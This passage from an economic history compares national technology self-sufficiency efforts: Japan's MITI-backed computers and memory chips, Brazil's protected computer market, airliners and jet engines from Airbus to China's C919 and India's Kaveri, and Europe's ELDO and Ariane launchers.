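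The companies couldn't learn to build a good computer from patents, so between 1961 and 1964 many of them arranged to get technology from IBM's American competitors, much as CII later did in France. MITI also obstructed imports of IBM's 1401 and gave domestic machines priority in public institutions. Anchordoguy (1988) estimates in *Mastering the market* that government offices used about a quarter of Japanese-made computers in the 1960s.

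MITI had wanted a single state-sponsored company to design, build and sell all of Japan's computers. The manufacturers refused and the finance ministry was reluctant to pay, so MITI settled for dividing up the work. The companies made their own competing computers, while Fujitsu, Oki and NEC shared research on a large computer called FONTAC, with up to 350 million yen in subsidies. They finished it in 1964 and never sold it, but used what they learned in their own products.

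To support sales, MITI and seven manufacturers set up a leasing company, the Japan Electronic Computer Company (JECC), in August 1961. IBM rented out its computers and could afford to wait years to recover its costs, but the Japanese companies could not. JECC bought their machines outright and charged customers a monthly fee of one forty-fourth of the price. When a customer returned a computer, its maker had to buy it back at its remaining value on JECC's books, so a company bore the cost if its machines went out of date quickly.

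From 1968, domestic computers led foreign ones in Japan in both sales value and number installed. In 1971, MITI asked the six remaining computer companies to form three pairs to compete with IBM's System/370, then about a year old. Their new ranges began to appear in 1974, roughly four years after IBM's, compared with a lag of seven or eight years for the Soviet bloc. Japan opened its computer market completely on 1 April 1976, and the flood of imports that some had feared did not come.

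According to Anchordoguy's *Computers Inc*, strong competition among Japanese computer companies prevented the sluggishness that protection can cause. Software did much worse. Rapp (1995), in *Soft Policies and Hard Competition*, finds that government support failed to produce an internationally competitive software industry, and that foreign producers did well in Japan.

### The VLSI project and memory chips

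In 1976 MITI turned to computer chips. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, along with two joint ventures they owned, formed a research association for very large-scale integration (VLSI), which means packing huge numbers of transistors onto one chip. Their researchers worked for four years in a joint laboratory on manufacturing problems that the companies had agreed not to compete over.

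Accounts of the project's cost differ. METI, the ministry that succeeded MITI, puts it at about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan gives 110 billion yen. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) gives $200 million in funds plus interest-free loans. METI reports that the association developed the most advanced techniques of the time for making fine circuits, and that products using its results brought in over 2.2 trillion yen in five years. The project didn't necessarily cause those sales, since the companies would presumably have sold chips without it.

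Japan's big success was in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. Its share of the world DRAM market rose from under 30% in 1978 to about 75% in 1986, while the American share fell from 70% to 20%. The museum's *DRAM capacity increases, the shift to CMOS advances* puts Japan's peak share of production at 90%.

DRAM technology kept advancing, but in ways that were unusually favorable to newcomers. A new generation of chips, storing four times as much as the last, arrived about every three years, and a newcomer could skip the old generation and start with the next. Chips from different makers were also almost perfectly interchangeable, so a customer could switch suppliers without rewriting any programs. The need to rewrite programs had tied French payroll departments to IBM.

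Japanese companies twice won a large share of the market for memory chips (DRAMs), both times around a recession. American chipmakers invested cautiously after the slump of 1974–75 and could not meet demand when it surged in 1977. By 1979 Japan had 40% of the market for 16-kilobit chips. Japanese companies kept investing during the recession of 1981–82, and by the end of 1981 they had 70% of the market for the next generation, the 64-kilobit chips. Between 1978 and 1985 they spent about 28% of their sales on plant and equipment, compared with 16% for American companies. Another slump in 1985 drove out every American company that made DRAMs mainly for sale to others, except Texas Instruments and Micron.

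Japan led the chip industry as a whole for less time. METI puts Japan's share of the world market at 28% in 1975 and 52% in 1988. Personal computers drove the market in the 1990s, and the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan says Japanese manufacturers failed to take advantage of that demand. Their share later fell to less than half its peak. American companies had moved into microprocessors, and South Korean companies were competing in memory chips.

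### How much credit the ministry deserves

In *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, a shorter version of the same study, Irwin writes that sympathisers of the American companies "wholly exaggerated" MITI's role in the chip industry. Those companies were asking Washington for help against Japan, so they had a reason to exaggerate it. In the longer version, Irwin grants the government a "modest role". He gives more weight to Japan's consumer electronics industry, which accounted for 47% of the country's demand for chips in 1984, compared with 8% in the United States. The large Japanese chipmakers also made televisions and computers, and many had close ties to a bank that would support them through a bad year.

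The timing and size of Japan's subsidies both support Irwin's view. Japanese companies already had 40% of the 16-kilobit market before the VLSI project could have had much effect on their factories. METI estimates that subsidies came to no more than 0.5% of the participating companies' sales between 1973 and 1984, far below the recent rate for Chinese chipmakers.

MITI deserves more credit for the computer industry of the 1960s. Without the patent deal, the delay to IBM's 1401 and JECC's money, IBM would probably have taken most of the market before the Japanese companies had anything good to sell. But MITI had asked for a single national company, and the industry succeeded under a different arrangement. MITI did get a single company in airliners, where the manufacturers had little reason to cut costs and the company ran up heavy losses. Shimamoto concludes that Japanese industries sometimes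 flourished best when the ministry's plans went wrong.

### The Fifth Generation project

Until the 1980s Japan's computer makers had mostly followed IBM. With the Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992, MITI tried to get ahead by building a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. The project was based on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Special machines would do this on many processors at once. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

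The announcement alarmed Americans. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces a June 1992 New York Times article, which says that American companies responded by forming a research consortium in Texas and that the Defense Department began a large programme on intelligent machines partly for the same reason. The article was mainly about the project's disappointing end. The project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted, and MITI was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

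Shapiro (1992), whom the organisers invited to evaluate the project, judged it more favourably. He thought it had met its technical goals, including a complete operating system written in a logic programming language. Its applications showed that the approach was practical but not that it was better than the alternatives. Shapiro blamed this partly on the project's staff, who had invented the applications themselves instead of leaving them to people who needed them. The other evaluators agreed that the software had less impact because it ran only on the project's special machines.

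These evaluators were hardly neutral, since most of them worked on logic programming and they wanted MITI to continue the funding. Shapiro described their workshop as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present. Even so, the evaluators could point to little commercial use.

Part of the project's approach was sound. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the enormous gains from parallel processing, which did become essential to AI, though for training neural networks and not for running logic programs. According to the New York Times article, the project also trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers. Its approach had seemed wise in 1982, but by 1992 the industry had moved in a different direction. MITI's earlier computer projects had IBM's products as proof that such machines could be built and that customers would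 buy them, whereas anyone trying to overtake the leader has no such proof.

### Brazil's reserved market

Brazil's military government began reserving the small-computer market for domestic companies in 1977. IBM and Burroughs could still make mainframes in Brazil, but *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (Luzio and Greenstein, 1993) reports that the policy shut foreign companies out of microcomputers almost completely. A secretariat under the National Security Council ran the policy from 1979, and Congress wrote it into law in 1984.

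Brazil's computer industry grew quickly. *The State and Technology Policy* (Castells, Bornstein and colleagues, 1988) counts nine computing companies there in 1977, six of them foreign, and 274 in 1985, 247 of them Brazilian. Imported content fell from 28% of the Brazilian companies' sales in 1979 to 7.5% in 1982. Some of the larger Brazilian companies began with foreign licences, including one from Fujitsu. The microcomputer makers, which mostly reverse-engineered IBM and Apple machines, made 614 units in 1980 and about 183,000 in 1986.

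Luzio and Greenstein measured what this cost the people who bought the machines. They took advertised prices from the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* for 31 quarters, from October 1984 to July 1992, covering 513 Brazilian models. Raw prices would have misled them, because a computer of 1992 was far better than one of 1984. They therefore used a hedonic regression, which estimates how much each feature adds to the price:

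log(price) = constant + effects of features + effect of the model's age + effect of the quarter

The features included memory, disk capacity and processor type. The quarter's remaining effect is the change in price for a computer of unchanged quality. The two economists then compared this change with similar American estimates.

The dollar price of a Brazilian computer of a given quality fell by about 4.6% a quarter before 1990, but Brazil still fell further behind the United States. Brazilian computers in 1985 offered the same value for money as American ones had in mid-1981, and by 1990 the lag had grown to more than five years. At that rate of decline, prices halve in just under four years, so even a lag of that length means paying about double.

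Luzio and Greenstein estimate that a Brazilian computer cost 70 to 100% more than its American equivalent. That fits their estimate for 1984, when the American machine cost 53% as much as the Brazilian one, but not for 1988, when it cost 79% as much, which implies an extra cost of only about 27%. Official exchange rates, which the government sometimes froze, make the price comparison for any single year unreliable, so the lag is probably the safer measure.

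They also estimated how much buyers would have gained from access to American prices. The 1993 version put the gain at $716 million over 1984–88, about a third of all spending on legal Brazilian microcomputers. The 1995 article lowered the share to nearly 20%. These estimates overstate the loss to the country as a whole, because part of what buyers lost went to Brazilian manufacturers, but they also leave out whatever the buyers' own businesses lost by using worse computers.

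### Why the policy ended, and what it left behind

Many Brazilians evaded the reserve. By one estimate, smuggled machines made up 65% of the personal computer market by 1991. Large companies and public bodies had to buy Brazilian computers because they were easy targets for raids. Exporters such as the car industry, which needed computer-controlled machine tools, found the policy especially costly. The policy had little popular support, and Fernando Collor promised during his presidential campaign to phase it out by the end of 1992.

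Computer prices in Brazil fell sharply after President Fernando Collor took office in 1990. The quarterly rate of decline rose to 15% in dollars, but only from 6.6% to 9.4% in constant Brazilian currency. Some manufacturers had evidently been charging more than they needed to, and others closed product lines that could not compete. Several manufacturers declined steeply. Many engineers lost their jobs, and those who stayed often became sales representatives for joint ventures with multinationals.

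Beck defends the policy in *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990*, arguing that the Brazilian state drew local finance and industry into computing, built up technical skills and limited the influence of foreign companies for more than a decade. Banks are the best example. They held shares in several computer makers, and in 1984 Brazilian factories sold more than 35,000 financial terminals. Rapid inflation gave banks a strong reason to process payments quickly, and a nearby manufacturer could build what they wanted. It's unclear how many of these systems the banks would have bought from foreign companies in an open market.

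Castells and colleagues report that Brazil had 75 research scientists per million people in 1974 and 208 in 1978. This is weak evidence that the reserve improved training, because most of the rise must have come before the reserve could have had much effect. The companies did employ engineers to design computers, which a foreign assembly plant might not have done. Whether that was worth the higher prices depends on what the engineers did after 1990, and Luzio and Greenstein's account of that is discouraging.

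### Why Japan did better

Market size explains part of the difference. In 1986 Brazil's ten largest manufacturers supplied about 80% of the legal market, an average of roughly 15,000 microcomputers each. Each manufacturer therefore had very few sales over which to spread the cost of a new design. But the Soviet bloc had a large captive market and fell at least as far behind.

Exports are a more promising explanation. Brazilian computer makers sold almost nothing abroad, so few foreign customers compared their products with the alternatives. Castells and colleagues contrast them with the aircraft maker Embraer, which aimed at foreign buyers from the start and succeeded. But some of the exporting was a result of success, since Japan's computer makers established themselves at home before they became important exporters, and companies with good products find it easier to export.

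Timing also hurt Brazil, because microcomputers changed much faster than mainframes. A mainframe that arrived four years late could still sell for a while before IBM replaced the original, but 59% of the microcomputer price listings in Luzio and Greenstein's data were for models no more than a year old.

Both countries had access to American designs but differed in their ability to use them. Japan's computer makers were large electronics companies that made their own chips, while Brazilian rules forced manufacturers to buy many parts from local suppliers at two to five times world prices. Poor components had also held back the Soviet Ryad computers.

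Anchordoguy's explanation, competition among domestic companies, can't be sufficient, because Brazil had such competition too, with 14 microcomputer makers by January 1982. None of them faced a foreign rival selling legally in the same market, whereas Japanese companies faced IBM, which made computers in Japan from 1963. Japan sheltered its companies for a few years and then exposed them to increasing competition. France exposed CII to IBM from the beginning, and the Soviet bloc and Brazil kept IBM away from their protected manufacturers. The timing of foreign competition fits all four cases, but Japan also had by far the strongest electronics companies of the four, and the cases are too few to tell which of the two explains the difference.

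Japan's drive in computers and chips reached the first of the five outcomes, matching the leaders. Japan held that position in memory chips for several generations before losing much of its share, but it remained weak in software. The Fifth Generation project doesn't count as a self-sufficiency drive because no foreign country had the technology it was trying to build. Brazil ended in the fourth outcome, with a domestic industry that survived mainly through partnerships with foreign companies.

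## Airliners and jet engines

Brazil did better than Japan in jet airliners, although Japan had done far better in computers. Brazil's Embraer became a leading maker of smaller jets. Mitsubishi spent about a trillion yen on a regional jet, the SpaceJet, and cancelled it in 2023. Airbus, which several European governments backed together, is the only newcomer since 1970 to match the American leaders in large jets. Even Airbus gets many of its engines from American companies and their joint ventures.

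### Why large jets are hard to catch up with

Building a safe aircraft that carries 150 people is a fixed threshold that several countries have crossed. To sell the aircraft, they have to keep up with a moving frontier, because airlines compare it with the best on offer and fuel is one of their largest costs. When Airbus brought out a version of its A320 with new engines in 2016, it promised airlines a fuel saving of about 15%, which made rival designs less attractive. But this frontier moves slowly enough that a jet that arrives five years late can still find buyers. The new version came 28 years after the original A320 entered service in 1988, while IBM took about six years to go from System/360 to System/370.

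Development costs are the bigger obstacle. Airbus spent around $15 billion developing its A350, and Boeing spent perhaps twice that on its 787, which ran years late. A maker pays most of this before it delivers any aircraft, then has to recover it from a few thousand sales at best. Lockheed sold 250 TriStars, about half of what it needed to break even, and left the airliner business in the 1980s, even though it was an American company with plenty of military work.

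The first aircraft off a production line cost the most to build. In 1936 the American engineer T. P. Wright found that the labour needed for each aircraft fell by about 20% every time a factory's total output doubled. By that rule, the nth aircraft takes n^(−0.32) times as much labour as the first, so the hundredth takes about 23% as much and the thousandth about 11%. A newcomer whose rival has already built a thousand must sell at a loss, or get help from its government, until it has built many of its own.

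Finally, the maker has to convince a safety regulator that the design will survive even unlikely failures. Foreign airlines usually want approval from the American or European regulator as well as the maker's home regulator.

At least twelve states besides the United States have tried to build jet airliners of their own.

| State | Main jet airliners | What became of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Comet, VC10, Trident, One-Eleven, BAe 146 | Production ended in the early 2000s; Britain makes wings for Airbus |
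| France | Caravelle, Mercure, Concorde (with Britain) | Moved into Airbus |
| West Germany | VFW 614 | Ended in 1977 after 19 aircraft; moved into Airbus |
| East Germany | Baade 152 | Cancelled in 1961, before any airline flew it |
| Netherlands | Fokker F28, Fokker 100 | Sold several hundred; Fokker went bankrupt in 1996 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | Many Tupolev, Ilyushin and Yakovlev types; Superjet, MC-21 | Large output for a captive market, small output since 1991; replacing Western parts since 2022 |
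| Ukraine | Antonov An-148 and An-158 | A few dozen aircraft |
| Canada | Avro Jetliner, Bombardier CRJ and CSeries | Success in small jets; Bombardier sold the CSeries to Airbus and the CRJ business to Mitsubishi |
| Brazil | Embraer ERJ and E-Jet families | Still a leading maker of smaller jets |
| Indonesia | N-2130 | Abandoned after the financial crisis of 1997–98 |
| Japan | SpaceJet | Cancelled in 2023 |
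| China | Y-10, C909, C919 | Abandoned the Y-10 in the 1980s; the other two fly with foreign engines |

Britain started in the lead in jet airliners. Its Comet carried the first jet passengers in 1952, but fatal crashes caused by metal fatigue grounded it in 1954. A redesigned Comet returned in October 1958, three weeks before Boeing's larger 707 entered regular service.

### Airbus

France and West Germany agreed to build the first Airbus, the A300, in May 1969. Britain had just pulled out because it doubted the aircraft would sell, though the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed on to make the wings. Spain joined in 1971 and Britain came back in 1979. Archibugi (2026), in *Building the Technological Competences for a European Renaissance*, notes that the established American and Soviet makers relied heavily on military orders, while Airbus set out to build purely civil aircraft.

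The partners chose to build a wide-body jet with only two engines, which American manufacturers didn't offer. The A300 entered service in 1974, but airlines hesitated to buy it, and from late 1975 Airbus went more than a year without a sale. In 1977 Airbus lent four A300s to the American carrier Eastern Air Lines rent-free for six months, and Eastern then ordered 23.

Airbus seems to have lost money for roughly its first two decades, though it published no full accounts in those years. A private company would probably not have survived that. Airbus had launch aid, a government loan for developing a particular aircraft, which the company repays through a levy on each one sold. If the aircraft fails, the government bears much of the loss. A 1990 study for the US Commerce Department, which was not a neutral party, estimated that European governments had committed $13.5 billion in support by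 then. The United States and the European Union fought over subsidies at the World Trade Organization for years, and it eventually ruled against both.

Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 34 years after its launch, which is a long time for governments to stay patient. Archibugi makes its rise sound slower than it was, writing that Airbus needed half a century to build up its skills and became the largest company in the industry in 2019. He wants Europe to repeat this success with public digital companies, and others have called for an "Airbus for AI", but he also calls Airbus Europe's only business success of this kind. Unidata, the European computer group, is one of the failures.

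Airbus and Unidata had similar partners, but Unidata collapsed once France withdrew, whereas Airbus kept its British wing-maker when Britain left. Each Airbus partner built a fixed part of every aircraft, and one organisation in Toulouse sold the result. Airbus also had more time to find buyers, because an A300 that nobody bought in 1976 was still competitive in 1978, while a computer might not have been.

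Airbus never became self-sufficient in engines. Rolls-Royce was supposed to power the A300 but put its effort into the TriStar's engine instead, and the A300 flew with engines from the American company General Electric (GE). In the early 1970s GE and the French company Snecma, now Safran, planned a smaller engine together. The US government at first refused an export licence because GE's half, the hot core, came from a bomber engine. In 1973 Nixon and the French president, Georges Pompidou, agreed that the project could go ahead if GE built the core in the United States. GE and Snecma's joint venture, CFM International, has supplied engines for the A320 family since the first A320.

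Airlines buying today's A320neo choose between an engine from CFM, which is half-owned by GE, and one from Pratt & Whitney, another American company. An American embargo would therefore stop production of that plane, Airbus's best-selling aircraft. Rolls-Royce, a European supplier, makes the engines for Airbus's bigger jets, such as the A350.

### The C919

China began its current attempt in 2008, when the government founded the Commercial Aircraft Corporation of China, or COMAC. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2020 that COMAC had received $49 billion to $72 billion in state-related support. Its C919, which competes with the A320neo, first flew in May 2017 and carried its first paying passengers in May 2023, fifteen years after COMAC's founding. The A300 took five years from the Franco-German agreement to airline service.

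Global Times' *C919's average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320's level* (2026) counts 43 C919 deliveries by the end of September 2026, including 11 that year. Airbus delivers about fifty A320-family jets in an average month. Each C919 made 3.2 flights a day, compared with 3.7 for the A320. Global Times is a state newspaper with reason to present the C919 favorably, but if the figures are right, the aircraft works well enough and COMAC's main difficulty is building it in quantity.

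The C919 has also been hard to sell abroad. All but one of the 43 went to China's three big state airlines. *EU test pilots find 'no major hardware risks' with China's C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) reports that European pilots were finishing their test flights in July 2026, but that European approval had no date yet. That November, a US congressional report urged Washington not to approve any Chinese airliner (Chu, 2026, *US congressional report calling for Chinese-made planes to be denied certification*).

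COMAC's C919 uses CFM's LEAP-1C engine, and its smaller C909 uses a GE engine. In late May 2025 the United States stopped exports of both engines, The Air Current confirmed. The Commerce Department said it had suspended some licences or added new requirements while it reviewed strategic exports to China. Two people familiar with the decision told the New York Times that it was a response to Chinese limits on critical minerals, according to the Daily Mirror's *US suspends engine sales to Chinese planemaker COMAC, New York Times reports*. GE confirmed on 7 July that deliveries had resumed, Bruno writes in *GE Confirms Engines Again Delivered To China*.

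The suspension lasted about five weeks and ended because the two governments struck a deal over rare earths, metals that American industry needs and whose supply China dominates. China regained access to the engines by threatening to withhold these metals.

The pressure returned in 2026. To prevent stockpiling, Washington has been limiting how many parts COMAC may import, and a draft rule would even have required licences for hydraulic fluid, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump aims to leverage US aircraft-part exports to China*. Nobody outside the governments seems to know whether the limits cover engines, according to airliners.de's *USA begrenzen Lieferungen von Flugzeugteilen an Comac* (2026). CAPA's *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026* finds that the company's deliveries fell 35% that year, and attributes the fall to poorer access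 to foreign parts and programmes that are still maturing.

### SpaceJet and Embraer

In 2008 Mitsubishi launched a regional jet for about 90 passengers and promised the first delivery for 2013. It already made the wings of the Boeing 787, and it avoided developing the hardest component by buying its engines from Pratt & Whitney. The jet first flew in November 2015. Mitsubishi's engineers then found that they would have to rearrange the wiring and electronics to meet the certification rules, which require an aircraft to keep flying after events such as a flood or explosion in an equipment bay. Mitsubishi had not learned how to prove a whole aircraft safe from making wings to Boeing's specification.

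Mitsubishi's jet was also too heavy for the regional partners of US airlines, whose contracts with their pilots limit the weight of the jets those partners may fly. Mitsubishi announced six delays, froze the programme in 2020 and cancelled it in February 2023. The government had contributed perhaps 50 billion yen of the programme's cost of roughly one trillion yen. The test aircraft had flown more than 3,900 hours, but Mitsubishi never delivered a jet to an airline.

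Embraer developed more slowly. Brazil's military government founded it as a state company in 1969 and had the air force order its aircraft. It began with a small propeller plane and worked up to larger aircraft in stages. It did not deliver its first regional jet until the 1990s, after it had nearly gone bankrupt and been privatized. Its E-Jets, which seat roughly 70 to 120 people, followed in 2004.

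Embraer imported engines and avionics from the start and concentrated on designing, assembling and certifying its aircraft. Brazil's computer makers, under the same government, had to buy many parts from local suppliers at several times the world price. This comparison is probably the best evidence in the Brazilian record that insisting on local parts did harm, though Embraer also had to satisfy foreign customers and the computer makers did not. Importing left Embraer permanently dependent on American engine makers, among others. Embraer has also stayed out of the market for larger jets, where Boeing and Airbus would fight back much harder. It belongs in the third of the five outcomes, strength in a niche.

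### Engines and India's Kaveri

Far fewer countries can make a good jet engine than can make an aircraft. Business Standard's *An unfinished mission* (2026) lists the United States, Britain, France, Russia and, since the late 2010s, China, and adds that four companies dominate the world market. Even fewer countries make large airliner engines that airlines would choose freely. GE, Pratt & Whitney and Rolls-Royce make complete ones, and Safran makes part of each CFM engine.

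The main difficulty is heat. An engine burns less fuel when its gas is hotter, and in a modern engine the gas entering the turbine is hot enough to melt the metal blades. Makers keep the blades solid by casting each one as a single crystal of nickel alloy, with fine channels inside that carry cooling air. Someone who cuts a blade open can see the channels and analyze the alloy, but still won't know how to cast thousands of blades without flaws.

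China has tried to get that knowledge by theft as well as by research. In 2022 an American court sentenced Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, to 20 years in prison for trying to steal GE's engine technology.

India did worse. In the late 1980s its Gas Turbine Research Establishment began developing the Kaveri, an engine for the country's own fighter, the Tejas. The Kaveri was meant to produce about 81 kilonewtons of thrust but reached only around 70, and it was overweight. Meanwhile, the Tejas grew heavier and needed more thrust. In 2008 the government separated the two programmes, and the Tejas flew with GE's F404.

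The dependence has delayed the aircraft even without an embargo. In July 2026 several finished airframes of the newest version, the Tejas Mk1A, were waiting for engines, IANS reported in *HAL Gets 7th GE Engine for Tejas Mk-1A Fighter* (2026). Rana's *GE ships three more F404 engines to HAL* (2026) reports that by September GE had shipped ten engines and the aircraft was more than two years late. India can't easily switch to a different engine because its engineers designed the airframe around the F404's size and performance, as Business Today's *Re engining the Tejas Mk1A* (2026) explains.

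India is still developing the Kaveri engine nearly forty years after starting. The Week's *Kaveri engine 2.0 for mid-life upgrade of IAF fighter jets* (2026) describes a redesign for an existing fighter, with a new compressor, single-crystal blades and a target thrust of 90 to 100 kilonewtons.

### Has imitation become harder?

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two researchers on military technology, think that cases like these reflect a general trend. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), they argue that as weapons grew more complex, making them came to depend on an industrial base and on experience that an imitator cannot simply copy. Many scholars had assumed that latecomers have an advantage because they can copy what the leader paid to invent. Gilli and Gilli argue that this was once roughly true of weapons but no longer is.

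The Gillis compare Germany's imitation of the British battleship Dreadnought with China's imitation of the American F-22 stealth fighter. Britain launched Dreadnought in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service by 1909. The F-22 entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed in 2017, at first with Russian engines. The Gillis judge that the J-20 still fell short, even though China had modern communications, globalised supply chains and stolen data. In War on the Rocks, a website on defence, they add that tiny imperfections can make a complex weapon fail, so an imitator has to find and fix many small problems that aren't covered in the plans.

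The political scientist Robert Farley objected that China trails the United States in stealth but leads everyone else. The Gillis take up this point in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). It matters a great deal to China's neighbours but less for counting who is at the frontier, because a country in second place and twelve years behind still fits the second outcome, independent but behind. Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh also challenged the article, and *Correspondence* (2019) prints their exchange with the Gillis.

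A more serious weakness is that the comparison varies both the weapon and the country imitating it. Germany in 1906 was one of the most advanced industrial countries, while China was still fairly poor when it began work on stealth fighters. The difference between the countries may explain the outcomes better than the difference between the weapons. Airbus supports this explanation. Its aircraft were far more complex than any battleship, but it had experienced engineers and free access to American suppliers, and it caught up.

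The argument also fits hardware better than software, because copying a turbine blade requires knowing how it was made, whereas Soviet programmers could copy an IBM program perfectly without knowing how it was written.

### When the airframe is domestic and the engine is not

If the supply of foreign engines and parts were cut off, COMAC would still have its factory, its designers and a fleet that could fly until the engines needed parts, but it couldn't deliver new aircraft once its stock of engines ran out. China therefore can't yet decide for itself how many airliners to build, which puts the C919 in the fourth outcome for now, a domestic industry that relies on foreign core components. AI chips play a part in national AI programmes similar to that of engines in the C919.

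By the same test Airbus isn't independent either, although it matched the leaders long ago. But it is less likely to be cut off, because half of CFM is French, Airbus is one of GE's most important customers, and a quarrel would hurt both sides. American engine makers also depend on China, since they need its rare earths for the coatings that protect hot parts. *China Eastern Picks CFM LEAP-1A Engines for 101 A320neo Family Jets* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that in November 2026 China Eastern, which has more C919s than any other airline, chose CFM engines for 101 new Airbus jets.

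China is close to having its own engine, the CJ-1000A. 于 (2026), in *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步*, expects the Chinese regulator to certify it in 2027 or 2028. COMAC must then test it on the C919 and win approval for the combination, because a new engine changes the loads on the structure and the airflow over the wing. The CJ-1000A is meant to burn 7% less fuel than the LEAP-1C, but CFM is already working on a successor for the mid-2030s that should save about 20%.

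Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at China Southern Airlines' Zhuhai base, says China wants the CJ-1000A to guarantee supply and give airlines a choice, not to replace imported engines entirely. To do that, the engine only has to be safe and reasonably economical, which is a fixed threshold. Persuading a foreign airline to choose it over CFM's next engine would be much harder.

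## Satellite launchers and navigation satellites

Fourteen states have put a satellite into orbit on a rocket of their own, far more than build airliners that foreign airlines want to buy. This is partly because the speed needed to reach orbit hasn't changed since 1957. A satellite in low orbit still has to travel at nearly eight kilometres a second. Staying competitive in the launch business is harder, as Europe has found since American rockets became reusable.

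### Who has reached orbit

| State | First satellite on its own rocket | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | October 1957 | Russia inherited the programme |
| United States | February 1958 | Launches more than any other state |
| France | November 1965 | Ended its national rocket in 1975; leads the European Ariane |
| Japan | February 1970 | Still launches |
| China | April 1970 | Second in number of launches |
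| Britain | October 1971 | Gave up the ability |
| India | July 1980 | Still launches |
| Israel | September 1988 | Launches small satellites occasionally |
| Iran | February 2009 | Launches small satellites |
| Italy | February 2012 | Leads the European Vega rocket |
| North Korea | December 2012 | Has launched a few satellites |
| South Korea | January 2013 | Began with a Russian first stage; all-Korean rocket in 2022 |
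| New Zealand | January 2018 | Launches by Rocket Lab, a company now based in the United States |
| Germany | September 2026 | Launch by a private company, Isar Aerospace |

Germany reached orbit almost 69 years after the Soviet Union, when doing so had become much easier. The European Space Agency's (ESA's) *Isar Aerospace achieves first launch to orbit from continental Europe* (2026) reports that Isar Aerospace succeeded on its second attempt, eight years after its founding, with ESA's backing. Its first rocket had flown for 30 seconds.

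Not every country that tried to build a satellite launcher has succeeded. Brazil, which did well with regional jets, failed with three launchers, the last of which exploded at the launch site in 2003 and killed 21 people.

Britain is the only state on the list that developed its own satellite launcher and then gave it up. Its government cancelled the Black Arrow rocket in July 1971 because American launches were cheaper. One rocket was ready, so the engineers successfully launched it from Australia three months later. Britain now belongs to ESA, through which France, Italy, Germany and other members share the Ariane and Vega rockets.

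Most countries never tried. More than eighty have operated satellites, so the great majority bought a launch or accepted one as a gift.

### ELDO, the rocket that nobody was in charge of

Europe's first joint satellite launcher, Europa, began as a way to reuse a British missile. Britain had spent over £100 million on Blue Streak before deciding that it took too long to fire in a nuclear war. In 1962 it persuaded several European countries and Australia to found the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), which would turn the missile into Europa's first stage. France supplied the second stage, West Germany the third and Italy the test satellites.

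The Europa rocket never put anything into orbit. Its estimated cost rose from $196 million to $626 million by 1967, and Britain, Italy and the Netherlands pulled back, which nearly doubled the bill for the others. In recollections published by Association Amicale des Anciens du CNES (2021), a society of retired staff from the French space agency, Jean-Pierre Morin blames a run of failures on the connections between different countries' equipment. No company was responsible for the rocket as a whole.

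The last flight, in November 1971, is the best example. Someone had left out a metal strap that should have connected the nose cone electrically to the rest of the rocket. Static electricity built up and discharged into the guidance equipment, and the rocket broke up and exploded. According to Badenoch's *Europe goes up with a bang*, the investigators found that the German team installing the British guidance units did not know how the units worked and took no responsibility for them.

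### The conditions on Symphonie

Europa was supposed to launch Symphonie, a pair of telecommunications satellites that France and West Germany agreed to build in 1967. The obvious alternative was an American rocket, and in 1968 NASA offered to launch the satellites for a fee, provided they were experimental. That condition, quoted in Venditti's *Europeanization of Space* (2019), ruled out regular commercial or government traffic.

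The United States wanted to protect Intelsat, the international consortium that ran the first global network of communications satellites. American companies had the most to gain from it. By 1972 the United States supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital and received 92% of its spending.

After ELDO cancelled Europa II in April 1973, France and West Germany had little choice but to launch their Symphonie satellites on American rockets. They confirmed in June 1974 that Symphonie was experimental, and an American rocket launched the first satellite that December. Frédéric d'Allest, who managed the Ariane project, later said that the United States had "forced" Europe "into submission".

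### What changed with Ariane

By early 1972 ELDO was planning a more advanced rocket, Europa III. André Lebeau, the programme director at CNES, thought it far too ambitious, mainly because its large second stage would burn liquid hydrogen, which is hard to handle. He wanted a rocket that had a 90% chance of sending one tonne towards geostationary orbit, even if it was crude. His colleagues designed a three-stage rocket, which became Ariane. Its first two stages used the same conventional engine, and only the small third stage burned hydrogen. The designers promised it in seven years instead of ten, for half the price of Europa III.

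France offered to pay 60% of the cost and all of any overrun beyond 20%. In return, CNES would run the programme. The French company Aérospatiale became "industrial architect", with authority over the technical specifications of the whole rocket, a job nobody had done at ELDO.

The other governments still had to agree, and in July 1973 most of them had doubts. West Germany preferred to build Spacelab, a laboratory for the American Space Shuttle, and Britain wanted a maritime communications satellite. Charles Hanin, the Belgian minister in the chair, met each delegation privately, because none would offer concessions in front of the rest. He also had a deadline, because NASA wanted an answer on Spacelab by mid-August. The ministers approved all three projects on the condition that none would go ahead without the others.

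That clause soon mattered, because Valéry Giscard d'Estaing became president of France in 1974 and put Ariane on a list of expensive programmes to cut. Roland Deschamps, who led the first design studies, recalls that the commitments to the partners helped to save it. A year later Giscard withdrew France from Unidata, the European computer group. Unidata had no comparable bargain in which each partner would lose a project it cared about if another left.

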